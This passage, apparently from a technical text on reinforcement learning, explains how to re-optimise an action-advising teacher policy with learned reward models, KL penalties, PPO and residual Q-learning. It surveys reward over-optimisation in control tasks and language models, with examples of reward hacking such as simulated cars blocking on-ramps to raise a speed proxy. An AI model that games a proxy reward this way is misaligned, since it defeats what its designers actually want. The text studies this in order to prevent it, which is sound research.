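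The penalty in item 4 depends on the policy being optimised, and programs often handle such terms inconsistently. Wang and colleagues examined the closely related entropy bonus, $-\alpha\ln\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$, which rewards a policy for staying random. The correct gradient counts the bonus as an ordinary reward at every step. One common variant counts it only at the current step, and another counts the current step twice. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, the correct version averaged 4,994 points, the current-step-only variant 3,292, and the double-counting variant −115. The current-step-only variant used a different bonus weight from the correct version, and their best runs were about equally good, so tuning may explain part of the gap between them. The double-counting variant learned nothing useful even though it used the same settings as the correct version.

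### Where the trajectories come from

A reward model scores states and actions, but the designers also need to know which state follows each action. A simulator is the most convenient source of this information because the teacher can run as many episodes as it needs. The designers need to fit a reward model only if the simulator does not return the target reward, which is often the case. For example, a physics simulator can predict how a robot moves, but only the student's users can judge whether it moved well.

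Without a simulator, the designers can fit a dynamics model to the student's transitions, but its errors accumulate over a trajectory. If the model predicts each next state correctly 99% of the time, only about 61% of its 50-step trajectories contain no mistake.

The designers can also reuse the student's trips with importance weights. The weights are unreliable over long trajectories, but for short tasks the student's data can be better than the teacher's. Suppose a beginner has taken each of the three routes ten times. The teacher takes route C, which crosses the bridge, once in 200 trips, so it would need about 2,000 trips to take it ten times.

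A simulator lets the teacher visit places that are missing from the student's record, such as route C if the student has never taken it. The reward model has no data for these places, so no observation supports its predictions there.

### One step on the three routes

Take the reward model that started from zero and never saw the bridge. It predicts returns of −10, −5 and −4 for routes A, B and C, so it overestimates C by 8 points and ranks it first. The teacher's predicted return is

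$$0.90(-10) + 0.095(-5) + 0.005(-4) = -9.495$$

With a step size of 1, the exact gradient changes the policy as follows.

| Route | Old probability | Advantage | Change in logit | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.900 | −0.505 | −0.4545 | 0.791 |
| B | 0.095 | 4.495 | +0.4270 | 0.202 |
| C | 0.005 | 5.495 | +0.0275 | 0.007 |

Each new probability is the old one multiplied by $e$ to the power of its logit change, then divided by the sum of these products. The true target return rises from −9.535 to about −9.01, so the step recovers roughly 0.5 of the 4.5 points the teacher was losing.

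Route C has the largest advantage, but its probability changes the least because the teacher almost never takes it. The teacher takes route B often enough for one step to double its probability. A limited number of steps therefore mostly corrects choices between actions the teacher already takes fairly often, and the teacher's advice also gives the student the most data on these actions.

The same step with the true returns would improve the policy slightly less, to −9.03. The model overestimates C, which slightly raises the teacher's predicted average return, so A falls further below that average and loses more probability. This advantage is accidental and very small. Much longer training with the model would still end at C, because the model predicts the highest return for it.

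In practice the teacher has to estimate the gradient from sampled trips. In a batch of ten trips, there is a 35% chance that the teacher takes A every time. All the returns are then equal, so the update is zero if the baseline is the batch average.

### Ways to limit the change

The simplest way to limit the update is to use a small number of steps $K$ and a small step size $\eta$. In the softmax example, a step of size 1 changes each logit by at most a quarter of the range of predicted returns. The range is 6, so three steps of size 0.1 change each logit by at most 0.45, and the ratio between any two routes' probabilities changes by a factor of at most about 2.5. This calculation assumes a separate logit for each action in each state. In a neural network, one update changes the policy in many states at once, including some that are missing from the batch.

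A suitable step size depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every predicted return by ten multiplies the gradient by ten, so a step size that was safe under the old reward can be far too large under a new one. Designers usually rescale the rewards or advantages to a standard size before each update.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method, limits how much the policy can gain from a change in probability. For each recorded action, it computes the ratio $q_t = \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)$, where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the batch, and maximises the average of

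$$\min\bigl\{q_t \hat A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(q_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\bigr\}$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, raising B's probability above 0.114 no longer improves this objective. But the ratio is 1 at the start of each batch, so clipping has no effect on the first gradient step, and the step in the example would still take B's probability to 0.202. Clipping works only if the designers take several small steps per batch.

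A trust region puts an explicit limit on the distance between the policies before and after an update. The usual distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\text{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi') = \sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi'(a)}$$

which is zero when the two policies are the same. If the designers set a limit of 0.01 on the divergence of the old policy from the new one, they would have to cut the step size in the example from 1 to about 0.5.

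Both limits apply only to a single update. After each batch, the reference point moves to the latest policy, so changes can accumulate. If B's probability grew by 20% per batch, it would pass one half after ten batches. A KL penalty to the original teacher $\pi_0$ limits the total change, because $\pi_0$ stays fixed.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single decision, the penalised objective is

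$$F(\pi) = \sum_a \pi(a)\hat R(a) - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_0)$$

where $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty and has no connection with the $\beta$ of Boltzmann rationality. To find the maximum, define the policy

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{\pi_0(a)\,e^{\hat R(a)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_b \pi_0(b)\,e^{\hat R(b)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $\hat R(a) = \beta\ln[\pi^*(a)/\pi_0(a)] + \beta\ln Z$. Substituting this into the objective, the terms in $\pi_0$ cancel and

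$$F(\pi) = \beta\ln Z - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The second is largest when the divergence is zero, so $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy. Each new probability is proportional to the old probability times $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy near the original teacher. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the policy concentrates on the action with the highest predicted reward. An action that the original teacher never takes keeps a probability of zero, whatever its reward.

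In a task with several steps, an action value replaces $\hat R(a)$. This value has to include the penalties that the agent will incur later, so the loop subtracts the penalty at every step before adding up the scores.

Stopping after a few gradient steps also keeps the policy near its starting point. With the natural policy gradient, limiting the number of steps has the same effect as the penalty. This variant multiplies the ordinary gradient by the inverse of a matrix that measures how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to its parameters. For a single softmax decision, this removes the factor $\pi(b)$ from the gradient, so each step adds $\eta\hat R(b)$ to the logit of $b$, apart from a constant shared by all logits, which doesn't affect the policy. After $K$ steps, the policy is proportional to $\pi_0(b)\,e^{K\eta\hat R(b)}$, which is the penalised optimum with $\beta = 1/(K\eta)$.

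The ordinary gradient keeps the factor $\pi(b)$, so it follows a different path. Three ordinary steps of size 1 and a penalty with $\beta = 1$ produce policies that diverge from the original teacher by about the same amount.

| Policy | A | B | C | KL from original | Predicted return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original teacher | 0.900 | 0.095 | 0.005 | 0 | −9.50 | −9.54 |
| One gradient step | 0.791 | 0.202 | 0.007 | 0.05 | −8.95 | −9.01 |
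| Three gradient steps | 0.063 | 0.932 | 0.005 | 1.96 | −5.31 | −5.35 |
| KL penalty, $\beta = 1$ | 0.053 | 0.829 | 0.119 | 2.02 | −5.15 | −6.09 |

The penalised policy has a higher predicted return but a lower true return, because it takes the bridge 12% of the time. Stopping early works better here because the model is wrong about an action the teacher rarely takes. If C were actually the best route, the teacher would learn to take it much sooner with the penalty.

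A penalty also has a lasting effect that early stopping does not. Suppose the mud charge is $m$ and the model predicts A and B correctly. The penalised policy prefers B to A only when

$$m > 2 + 2.25\beta$$

where 2.25 is $\ln(0.90/0.095)$, the old policy's preference for A. With $\beta = 1$, the charge has to exceed 4.25, although B is the better route for any charge above 2. Extra training does not help, since the penalised policy is already at its optimum. Gradient steps without a penalty would eventually move the teacher to B, though slowly if the charge is only just above 2.

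A disadvantage of early stopping is that the result depends on the step size, the batch size and the optimiser as well as on $K$, so a value of $K$ that works for one teacher may be wrong for another. In contrast, the penalised optimum depends only on $\pi_0$, $\hat R$ and $\beta$. Designers can combine a mild penalty with a limit on steps, and choose both by testing the policy on real target rewards.

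### Why a confident teacher moves slowly

A teacher that has finished training is often nearly deterministic. Suppose it takes route A with probability 0.999, B with 0.00095 and C with 0.00005, and the reward model is the same. One step of size 1 raises B's probability only to about 0.00096. This teacher needs about 110 steps to make B its most likely route, compared with two for the original teacher. Sampling makes the problem worse, because 90% of batches of 100 trips would contain only A.

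The gradient is small because the rewards that the teacher receives hardly vary. For a single softmax decision,

$$\lVert\nabla \hat J\rVert^2 = \sum_a \pi(a)^2\bigl[\hat R(a) - \hat J\bigr]^2 \le \sum_a \pi(a)\bigl[\hat R(a) - \hat J\bigr]^2 = \text{Var}_\pi(\hat R)$$

so the length of the gradient cannot exceed the standard deviation of the predicted reward under the teacher's own policy. This variance is 2.30 for the original teacher and 0.026 for the more confident one.

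Low variance can also come from the reward model. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that training can be slow even with an accurate reward model, if the model gives similar rewards to the outputs that the policy is likely to produce. This is because the gradient depends on the size of the gaps between rewards, while accuracy measures only the share of pairs that the model ranks in the right order. The "teacher" in the paper is the reward model and the student is a language model, but the result also applies to re-optimising an action-advising teacher.

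Suppose a second reward model predicts −5.1, −5 and −11 for the three routes. It ranks all three pairs correctly, while the flawed model ranks only one correctly. Both models' predictions span 6 points. But the second model puts A and B 0.1 points apart, so its predicted reward has a variance of only 0.17 under the original teacher. One step with this model lowers the true return from −9.535 to −9.537, while one step with the flawed model raises it to −9.01.

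Razin and colleagues derive a lower bound on the time policy gradient needs to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount. Other things equal, this bound is proportional to the variance to the power $-1/3$, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 multiplies the minimum time by ten. They also show that the higher derivatives are small when the gradient is small, so the gradient cannot grow quickly once training starts.

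They tested the idea by training a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on several reward models. They measured the true reward with a separate high-quality reward model that stood in for human preferences. They rescaled all the reward models to make their variances comparable. The reward models they trained for the test had variances from 0.31 to 0.63 and correctly ranked 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own outputs. Another reward model ranked every pair correctly but had a variance of only 0.11, and training on it raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on the less accurate ones.

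After one pass through the training data, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own outputs. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. The negative correlation does not mean that accuracy is harmful, because the comparison covered only a handful of reward models, and Razin and colleagues built one of them to be accurate but slow to improve the policy. In a second test with publicly available models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gain in its own score but not in the true reward, because it was inaccurate.

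In the first few passes, training on some of the learned models worked better than training directly on the true reward. With longer training, the true reward they produced levelled off sooner and could fall. Accurate models also tended to reach a given true reward with less KL divergence from the starting policy, which helps when the designers want to limit change.

Given these results, designers choosing a reward model for a limited number of steps should compute the predicted reward's variance under the teacher's current policy as well as its error on held-out trips. If the variance is low, $K$ steps will change the policy little, and the teacher may appear to need no correction. The variance depends on the policy, so a model that works well for one teacher can leave another almost unchanged.

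The designers can speed up a confident teacher's learning by raising the step size, mixing in some random actions before training, or adding an entropy bonus. In theory, the natural policy gradient also solves the problem. One natural step of size 1 would raise the confident teacher's probability of B from 0.00095 to about 0.12. Razin and colleagues consider this method impractical for large language models because it requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter, but it may be feasible for a small teacher network. All of these remedies also make it easier for the teacher to reach rare actions, where the reward model is least reliable.

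### Adapting the teacher to an added reward

In some tasks the target reward adds a term to the training reward, such as a preference for one lane of a highway. The designers may know this term without knowing the training reward, especially if the teacher learned by imitating people. *Residual Q-Learning* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2023) shows how to adapt a policy in this case. The target reward is $\omega R + R_+$, where $R_+$ is the known added term and $\omega$ is the weight of the unknown training reward $R$.

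The method assumes that the old policy maximises return plus $\alpha$ times its entropy, a measure of randomness. Such a policy is Boltzmann-rational: its probabilities are proportional to $e^{Q^*(s,a)/\alpha}$, where $Q^*$ includes future entropy bonuses. Taking logarithms gives the values up to a constant $\alpha\ln Z_s$ for each state:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \alpha\ln\pi_0(a \mid s) + \alpha\ln Z_s$$

Let $\hat Q$ be the value function for the new reward. Instead of learning $\hat Q$, the agent learns the residual $Q_+ = \hat Q - \omega Q^*$. Writing $R$ in terms of $Q^*$ and substituting into the usual update makes both $R$ and the constants $Z_s$ cancel:

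$$Q_+(s,a) \leftarrow R_+(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Bigl[\hat\alpha\ln\sum_{a'}\exp\frac{Q_+(s',a') + \omega\alpha\ln\pi_0(a' \mid s')}{\hat\alpha}\Bigr]$$

Here $\hat\alpha$ is the new policy's entropy weight, and that policy is proportional to $\exp\bigl\{[Q_+(s,a) + \omega\alpha\ln\pi_0(a \mid s)]/\hat\alpha\bigr\}$. The designers do not need to know $\alpha$, because they can treat $\omega\alpha$ as one adjustable number.

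The added returns for the three routes are −7, 0 and −4. With $\omega$, $\alpha$ and $\hat\alpha$ all equal to 1, the new probabilities are proportional to $0.90e^{-7}$, $0.095$ and $0.005e^{-4}$. The teacher then takes B 99% of the time, which gives a target return of about −5.05. The teacher needs no information about the training reward because its old probabilities already reflect that reward closely.

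Li and colleagues tested the method on four control tasks. In a parking task, the old policy parked successfully 99.1% of the time but stayed within the lines of the parking space in only 57.6% of trips. After training with an added penalty for touching the lines, it parked successfully 98.7% of the time and stayed within the lines in 96.1% of trips. A policy first trained by imitation also improved, from 70.9% to 83.6% success and from 11.3% to 66.1% within the lines. The gain was small in Mountain Car, where unwanted actions fell from 42.3 to 37.9 per trip, compared with 27.9 for a policy trained on the full reward.

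Li and colleagues also tried adding a KL penalty to the reward at every step in the parking task, but training failed to find a policy that could park well. They argue that similar action probabilities do not guarantee success at the original task. But training also failed when they used the added reward plus the log probability of the old policy, which is mathematically equivalent to their own method, so part of the difficulty lay in the learning algorithm rather than the objective.

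Wang and colleagues use that same combined reward with PPO, which produces a policy-gradient version of the method. At each step, the score is

$$R_+(s,a) + \omega'\ln\pi_0(a \mid s) - \hat\alpha\ln\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

where $\omega' = \omega\alpha$. Setting $\omega' = \hat\alpha = \beta$ turns the last two terms into the KL penalty from the loop. The penalty is thus a special case of the residual method, and under the same entropy assumption it amounts to keeping the old reward and adding the new one.

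This is why the penalty has a lasting effect under a reward mismatch. If the loop's reward model predicts the whole target reward $R'$, the penalised policy is optimal for $R' + (\beta/\alpha)R$, with some added randomness. The old reward $R$ remains in the sum, even though the designers want to remove it. With a residual method, they should add the difference $R' - R$, which requires knowing the training reward. The method therefore suits a teacher that must meet an extra requirement better than one whose old objective was wrong for the student.

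Wang and colleagues compared the methods on three simulated robots. The table gives the average total of old and added rewards, using the best checkpoint from each of five runs.

| Policy | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy, unchanged | 5,357 | 5,134 | 4,875 |
| Trained on the added reward only | −1,314 | 3,715 | 4,341 |
| KL penalty | 5,419 | 3,864 | 4,019 |
| Residual PPO | 5,488 | 4,401 | 5,568 |
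| Trained on the full reward | 5,556 | 5,143 | 6,185 |

Residual PPO beat the KL penalty on all three robots, but it has an extra parameter to tune, and on HalfCheetah the difference is small compared with the variation between runs. In Hopper, every adapted policy did worse than the unchanged policy. The unchanged policy was already within ten points of the policy trained on the full reward, so re-optimising could improve it very little but could make it much worse. Measuring this gap first would have shown that it was better not to re-optimise the teacher.

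Several other methods build on the residual approach. *MEReQ* (2024) infers an unknown added reward from human interventions, then adapts the policy. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) uses a similar loop with a simpler signal, a reward of −1 whenever someone triggers an emergency stop. The agent collects trips, updates its policy by residual Q-learning and repeats until it performs acceptably. *Residual-MPPI* (2024) skips further training and plans each action online, scoring possible action sequences by the added reward and the old policy's log probabilities.

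*Residual Policy Learning* (2018) keeps the old policy fixed instead of re-optimising it, and learns a correction to add to its output, such as a small change in a motor command. It trains the correction on the new task's reward with ordinary reinforcement learning. This works when actions are numbers, but a correction can't be added to a discrete choice such as "take route A".

All the residual Q-learning methods depend on the old policy's action probabilities in states that the new policy visits. Li and colleagues call this the main limitation, since a teacher may have had little practice in those states. They suggest that the added reward include any known part of the original objective, such as avoiding collisions. For an action-advising teacher, the student's record can show which of those states the teacher has never handled.

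## What goes wrong when the reward model is poor

Re-optimisation raises the return that the reward model predicts, which helps only while the true target return also rises. Over-optimisation means training past the point where the true return starts to fall. If the reward model is poor enough, the true return falls from the first step.

### When a small change helps

Under a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the best policy for a single decision is proportional to $\pi_0(a)e^{\hat R(a)/\beta}$. Let $\lambda = 1/\beta$, so that $\lambda = 0$ gives the original teacher and a larger $\lambda$ means a weaker penalty. As $\lambda$ grows, the log probability of each action changes at the rate

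$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\ln\pi_\lambda(a) = \hat R(a) - \hat J(\pi_\lambda)$$

Let $R'(a)$ be the true target return of action $a$. Multiplying this rate by $\pi_\lambda(a)R'(a)$ and adding over the actions gives the rate of change of the true return:

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}J_{\text{target}}(\pi_\lambda) = \sum_a \pi_\lambda(a)\bigl[\hat R(a) - \hat J(\pi_\lambda)\bigr]R'(a) = \operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_\lambda}(\hat R, R')$$

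To first order, a small policy change towards the learned reward raises the true return only if the learned and true rewards have positive covariance under the teacher's current policy. This means that actions the model scores above the teacher's average must also tend to have above-average true rewards. An ordinary gradient step has a similar condition, but it weights actions by their squared probabilities, so rare actions count for even less.

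The size of the model's error doesn't appear in this condition. A model that overestimates every action by 100 points has the same covariance as a perfect one. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the same point about picking the best of several outputs, where a constant offset is harmless because it doesn't change the ranking.

### Weakening the penalty on the three routes

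The earlier model, which had no data on the bridge, predicts returns of −10, −5 and −4 for routes A, B and C. Under the original teacher, the covariance between these predictions and the true returns (−10, −5 and −12) is 2.08, so a small change to the policy helps. The table shows what happens as the designers weaken the penalty.

| $\beta$ | A | B | C | KL from original | Predicted return | True return |
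|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.900 | 0.095 | 0.005 | 0 | −9.50 | −9.54 |
| 2 | 0.417 | 0.536 | 0.047 | 0.71 | −7.04 | −7.41 |
| 1 | 0.053 | 0.829 | 0.119 | 2.02 | −5.15 | −6.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.000 | 0.720 | 0.280 | 2.58 | −4.72 | −6.96 |
| 0.25 | 0.000 | 0.258 | 0.742 | 3.97 | −4.26 | −10.19 |
| Towards 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5.30 | −4 | −12 |

The predicted return rises with each row down the table. The true return peaks at about −6.08, near $\beta = 0.93$, where the covariance reaches zero. When $\beta$ is below about 0.28, the teacher is worse than before the repair.

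A limited change helps here because the reward model is right about routes A and B, which together make up 99.5% of the original teacher's trips. At $\beta = 2$, route A has lost 48 percentage points of probability, 44 to B and only 4 to C. Ordinary gradient steps are safer still because they raise the probability of a rare action slowly. After the three steps in the previous section, the teacher would need more than a thousand further steps of the same size before C became the dominant route.

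With the penalty, a rare action with a higher predicted return becomes more likely than a common one when $\beta$ is below the difference in their predicted returns divided by the logarithm of the ratio of their original probabilities. For C and B this threshold is $1/\ln 19 \approx 0.34$. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example with three outputs of a language model. The worst output has a probability of 0.02 and a predicted reward of 0.64, and the best has a probability of 0.49 and a predicted reward of 0.62. The worst output becomes more likely than the best only when $\beta$ is below about 0.006, by the same formula. A slight overestimate of a rare action is therefore harmless until the optimisation is very strong.

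### A model that is wrong from the start

When the student has tried only B and C, the model that started from the training reward predicts −3, −5 and −12. It is wrong only about mud, but the teacher goes through mud nine times out of ten. The covariance is −0.75, so the true return falls as soon as training begins, reaching −9.93 at $\beta = 1$ and tending to −10. Training for fewer steps makes the drop smaller but never produces a gain.

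Designers who weighted the three routes equally would choose the wrong model. This model's predictions would then have a correlation of 0.56 with the true returns, against 0.09 for the model that never saw the bridge. When the routes are weighted by the teacher's probability of taking each one, the correlations are −0.60 and 0.93. Designers should measure the covariance on real trips by the current teacher before training, and again as the policy changes, because a covariance that is positive under one policy may be negative under another.

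### Evidence from control tasks

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested how often this happens in small MDPs (grid worlds, cliff walks, random environments and tree-shaped ones). They drew a true reward at random, mixed it with a second random reward to make proxies at different distances from it, and optimised each proxy with increasing strength. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. This share depends on how they sampled the rewards, and none of the proxies came from fitting a model to data, so it doesn't predict how often a learned reward will fail.

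Optimising a proxy reward can raise the true return at first and then lower it, and the reason is geometric. A policy's occupancy measure is the discounted frequency with which it takes each action in each state. The return is a linear function of these frequencies, and the possible frequencies form a polytope, a shape with flat sides. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90°, moving straight in the proxy's direction raises both returns. When the path reaches a side of the polytope, it has to turn, and the new direction can lower the true return while still raising the proxy return.

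For one choice between three routes, the polytope is a triangle with a route at each corner. The angle between the flawed model's rewards and the true ones is about 85°. The steepest path from the original teacher reaches the edge where route A has zero probability, at 42% B and 58% C. The true return there is −9.04, slightly better than at the start. The path then follows the edge to C, and the true return falls to −12.

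Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from this picture. If the designers know the angle is at most $\theta$, they stop when the predicted return gained per unit of distance drops below $\sin\theta$ times the length of the proxy reward vector, measured without the parts that cannot affect the ranking of policies. On the triangle, the gain along the edge is 0.71 and the threshold is 4.53, so the rule stops at −9.04. It prevents the fall but recovers only 0.5 of the 4.5 points the teacher was losing. The softmax gradient does far better because its curved path passes close to B, but the designers could not know this without knowing the true return of C.

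The experiments show the same trade-off. The rule prevented every fall, but it reduced the reward by 10% to 44% on average, depending on the environment. It also needs a correct bound on the angle, because if the designers underestimate $\theta$, the rule can in the worst case allow as much damage as training without it.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, require only that the proxy correlates with the true reward on the states and actions that a base policy visits. For a single decision, with $\pi_0$ as the base policy and correlation $\rho > 0$, they prove

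$$\frac{J_{\text{target}}(\pi) - J_{\text{target}}(\pi_0)}{\sigma'} \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\left[\frac{\hat J(\pi) - \hat J(\pi_0)}{\hat\sigma} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right], \qquad \chi^2 = \sum_a\frac{\pi(a)^2}{\pi_0(a)} - 1$$

where $\sigma'$ and $\hat\sigma$ are the standard deviations of the true and predicted rewards under $\pi_0$. The $\chi^2$ divergence grows very quickly when a policy often takes actions that were rare before. On the three routes, the bound guarantees a gain of 2.8 points at $\beta = 1$, where the actual gain is 3.4. At $\beta = 0.25$ it allows a loss of 0.66, which is almost exactly the actual loss.

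Using the bound requires an estimate of $\rho$, which can be badly wrong when coverage is poor. If the record contains only routes A and B, and the model fits both exactly, the estimated correlation is 1. The penalty weight that Laidlaw and colleagues recommend, $\hat\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, is then zero, even though this is when the teacher most needs a penalty.

In longer tasks, the bound applies to occupancy measures instead of action probabilities. Laidlaw and colleagues compared the two kinds of penalty in four control tasks. The table gives the median true reward over five runs.

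| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | $\chi^2$ penalty on states and actions visited | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

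Without a penalty, every policy did much worse than its base policy. In the traffic task, the proxy was average speed, and the trained cars blocked the on-ramps so that motorway traffic could flow freely. The KL penalty on actions prevented such failures but barely changed the result in the pandemic task and did not help in the glucose task. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the base policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. A teacher that gives advice at every step of a long task could cause similar drift. These results use the best penalty weight for each method, which designers can find only by measuring true reward. The $\chi^2$ penalty also needs an extra network to estimate how far the visited states have shifted.

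A repaired reward can also fail if the designers train on it for longer than they did while repairing it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) trained new policies on rewards that its method had corrected. Most still performed well, but in glucose control the policy deteriorated when trained for substantially more steps than the repair had used. The paper recommends using the same number of steps for the repair and the later training. Designers who re-optimise a teacher therefore have reason to test it again if they raise $K$.

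*CriticHack* (2026) shows that when robots learn from a visual reward model, an evaluation can hide the model's errors on the cases that optimisation makes more common. It also cites work in which such a model rewarded robots for handling the wrong object. None of these control experiments includes a teacher advising a student, but like advising, they involve a sequence of actions whose effects build up.

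### Evidence from language models

Over-optimisation has been studied more in language models, where a policy is trained with a reward model fitted to human comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) provides the best-known measurements. Human labels were too expensive, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced human labellers. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of them. They then optimised policies against each proxy and tracked the gold model's score.

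With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, two formulas fitted the gold score well:

$$\text{best-of-}n:\ d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad \text{reinforcement learning: } d\,(a - b\ln d)$$

Best-of-$n$ generates $n$ outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The coefficients $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model's size and data. The first curve peaks at $d = a/(2b)$ and the second at $\ln d = a/b - 1$. Reward models trained on more data gave higher gold scores and milder over-optimisation, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

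Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty made no measurable difference to the gold score at a given divergence, so it acted like early stopping. They warn that this result may depend on their settings. The three routes are a counterexample, because a penalty and early stopping give different true returns there at the same divergence.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four ways the true reward can change as selection gets stronger: it can improve throughout, improve and then decline, decline from the start, or decline and then improve. In the last case, anyone who stops at the first bad test misses the later improvement. When true rewards are available for tuning, the paper's method looks for the strength of selection at which the true reward peaks.

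Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that a small KL divergence gives no protection if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of a large error falls more slowly than exponentially with its size. Suppose the chance of a predicted reward above $x$ is $1/x^2$. A policy that moves a probability of $10/t$ onto outcomes with predicted rewards above $t$ raises the average prediction by at least 10. The KL divergence is about 0.011 at $t = 10{,}000$ and about 0.00015 at $t = 1{,}000{,}000$. The policy can therefore gain a high predicted reward while barely changing, and its true reward need not improve at all. If the chance falls as $e^{-x}$ instead, the same gain requires a divergence of nearly 10, however large $t$ is.

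By contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit. They sampled the scores of two open reward models on up to 30,000 texts and found them mostly consistent with light tails. But they doubt that errors are independent of the true reward in practice. The errors in the three-route example are not independent, because the whole error is on the worst route.

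Bounding the reward rules out the heavy-tailed case and is easy to do. If the designers cap every prediction at the best return in the student's record, C's prediction falls from −4 to −5 and ties with B. As the penalty approaches zero, the teacher takes B 95% of the time and C 5%, so its average true return is −5.35 instead of −12. However, the cap also hides any real improvement over the student's best recorded return.

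Retraining the reward model on new data reduces over-optimisation but does not remove it. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy and reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters, and used a 7-billion-parameter gold model to score the results. In the first round, the gold score turned negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive with every method of combining the comparisons. Pooling all the data worked best, and most methods gained little after the third round.

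Resetting the policy to the original model at the start of each round was the most robust choice. Policies that continued from the previous round's result could not recover once they had over-optimised, partly because they had lost the randomness needed to find other behaviour. A teacher that has become nearly certain of a bad route has the same difficulty recovering.

How far a policy can safely move depends on how much data the reward model has. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model each possible response as having an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a divergence limit of $D$, the gain over the base policy is at most

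$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{D,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The allowed divergence should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. With $p = 1$, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit on the gain by only about 38%, if $D$ is large enough not to matter.

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation. The exact formula does not carry over to action advising, because the rewards of a teacher's actions are not independent draws. One mud penalty, for example, affects every muddy route. But extra comparisons may still improve the reward model only slowly, particularly if they all come from the same few routes.

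A small divergence doesn't guarantee safety either. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a language model for legal reasoning on a reward that had almost no correlation with correct answers. Between steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The KL divergence was still below 0.01. The sample is small, but on a larger set of 320 questions, accuracy had fallen by 43 percentage points after training. The reward was wrong from the start, so stopping early would only have reduced the damage.

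### How bad advice feeds the next reward model

In action advising, the teacher's advice changes what the student does, and the student's experience then trains the next reward model. Bad advice can therefore lower the student's return now and worsen the data that should correct the teacher later.

With numerical rewards, as in the case of the repaired bridge, new trips correct an overestimated route but not an underestimated one. A teacher that overestimates route C and re-optimises with $\beta = 1$ sends an obedient student over the bridge on about 12% of trips, so there is a 92% chance of at least one crossing in 20 trips. After many rounds, the errors that remain tend to be unjustified warnings.

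If the teacher infers the reward from the actions of a fully obedient student, it nearly recovers its own training reward, and repeated rounds of re-optimisation then exaggerate that reward. The teacher's original odds of A over B are 9.5 to 1. With a Boltzmann consistency parameter of 1 and a KL weight of 1, each round multiplies the odds by 9.5, so they rise to 90 to 1 after one round and 850 to 1 after two. The teacher becomes almost certain of A without receiving any information about the target reward.

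A student that has learned the wrong route from its teacher may keep taking it after the designers correct the advice, so its new data would still over-represent that route.

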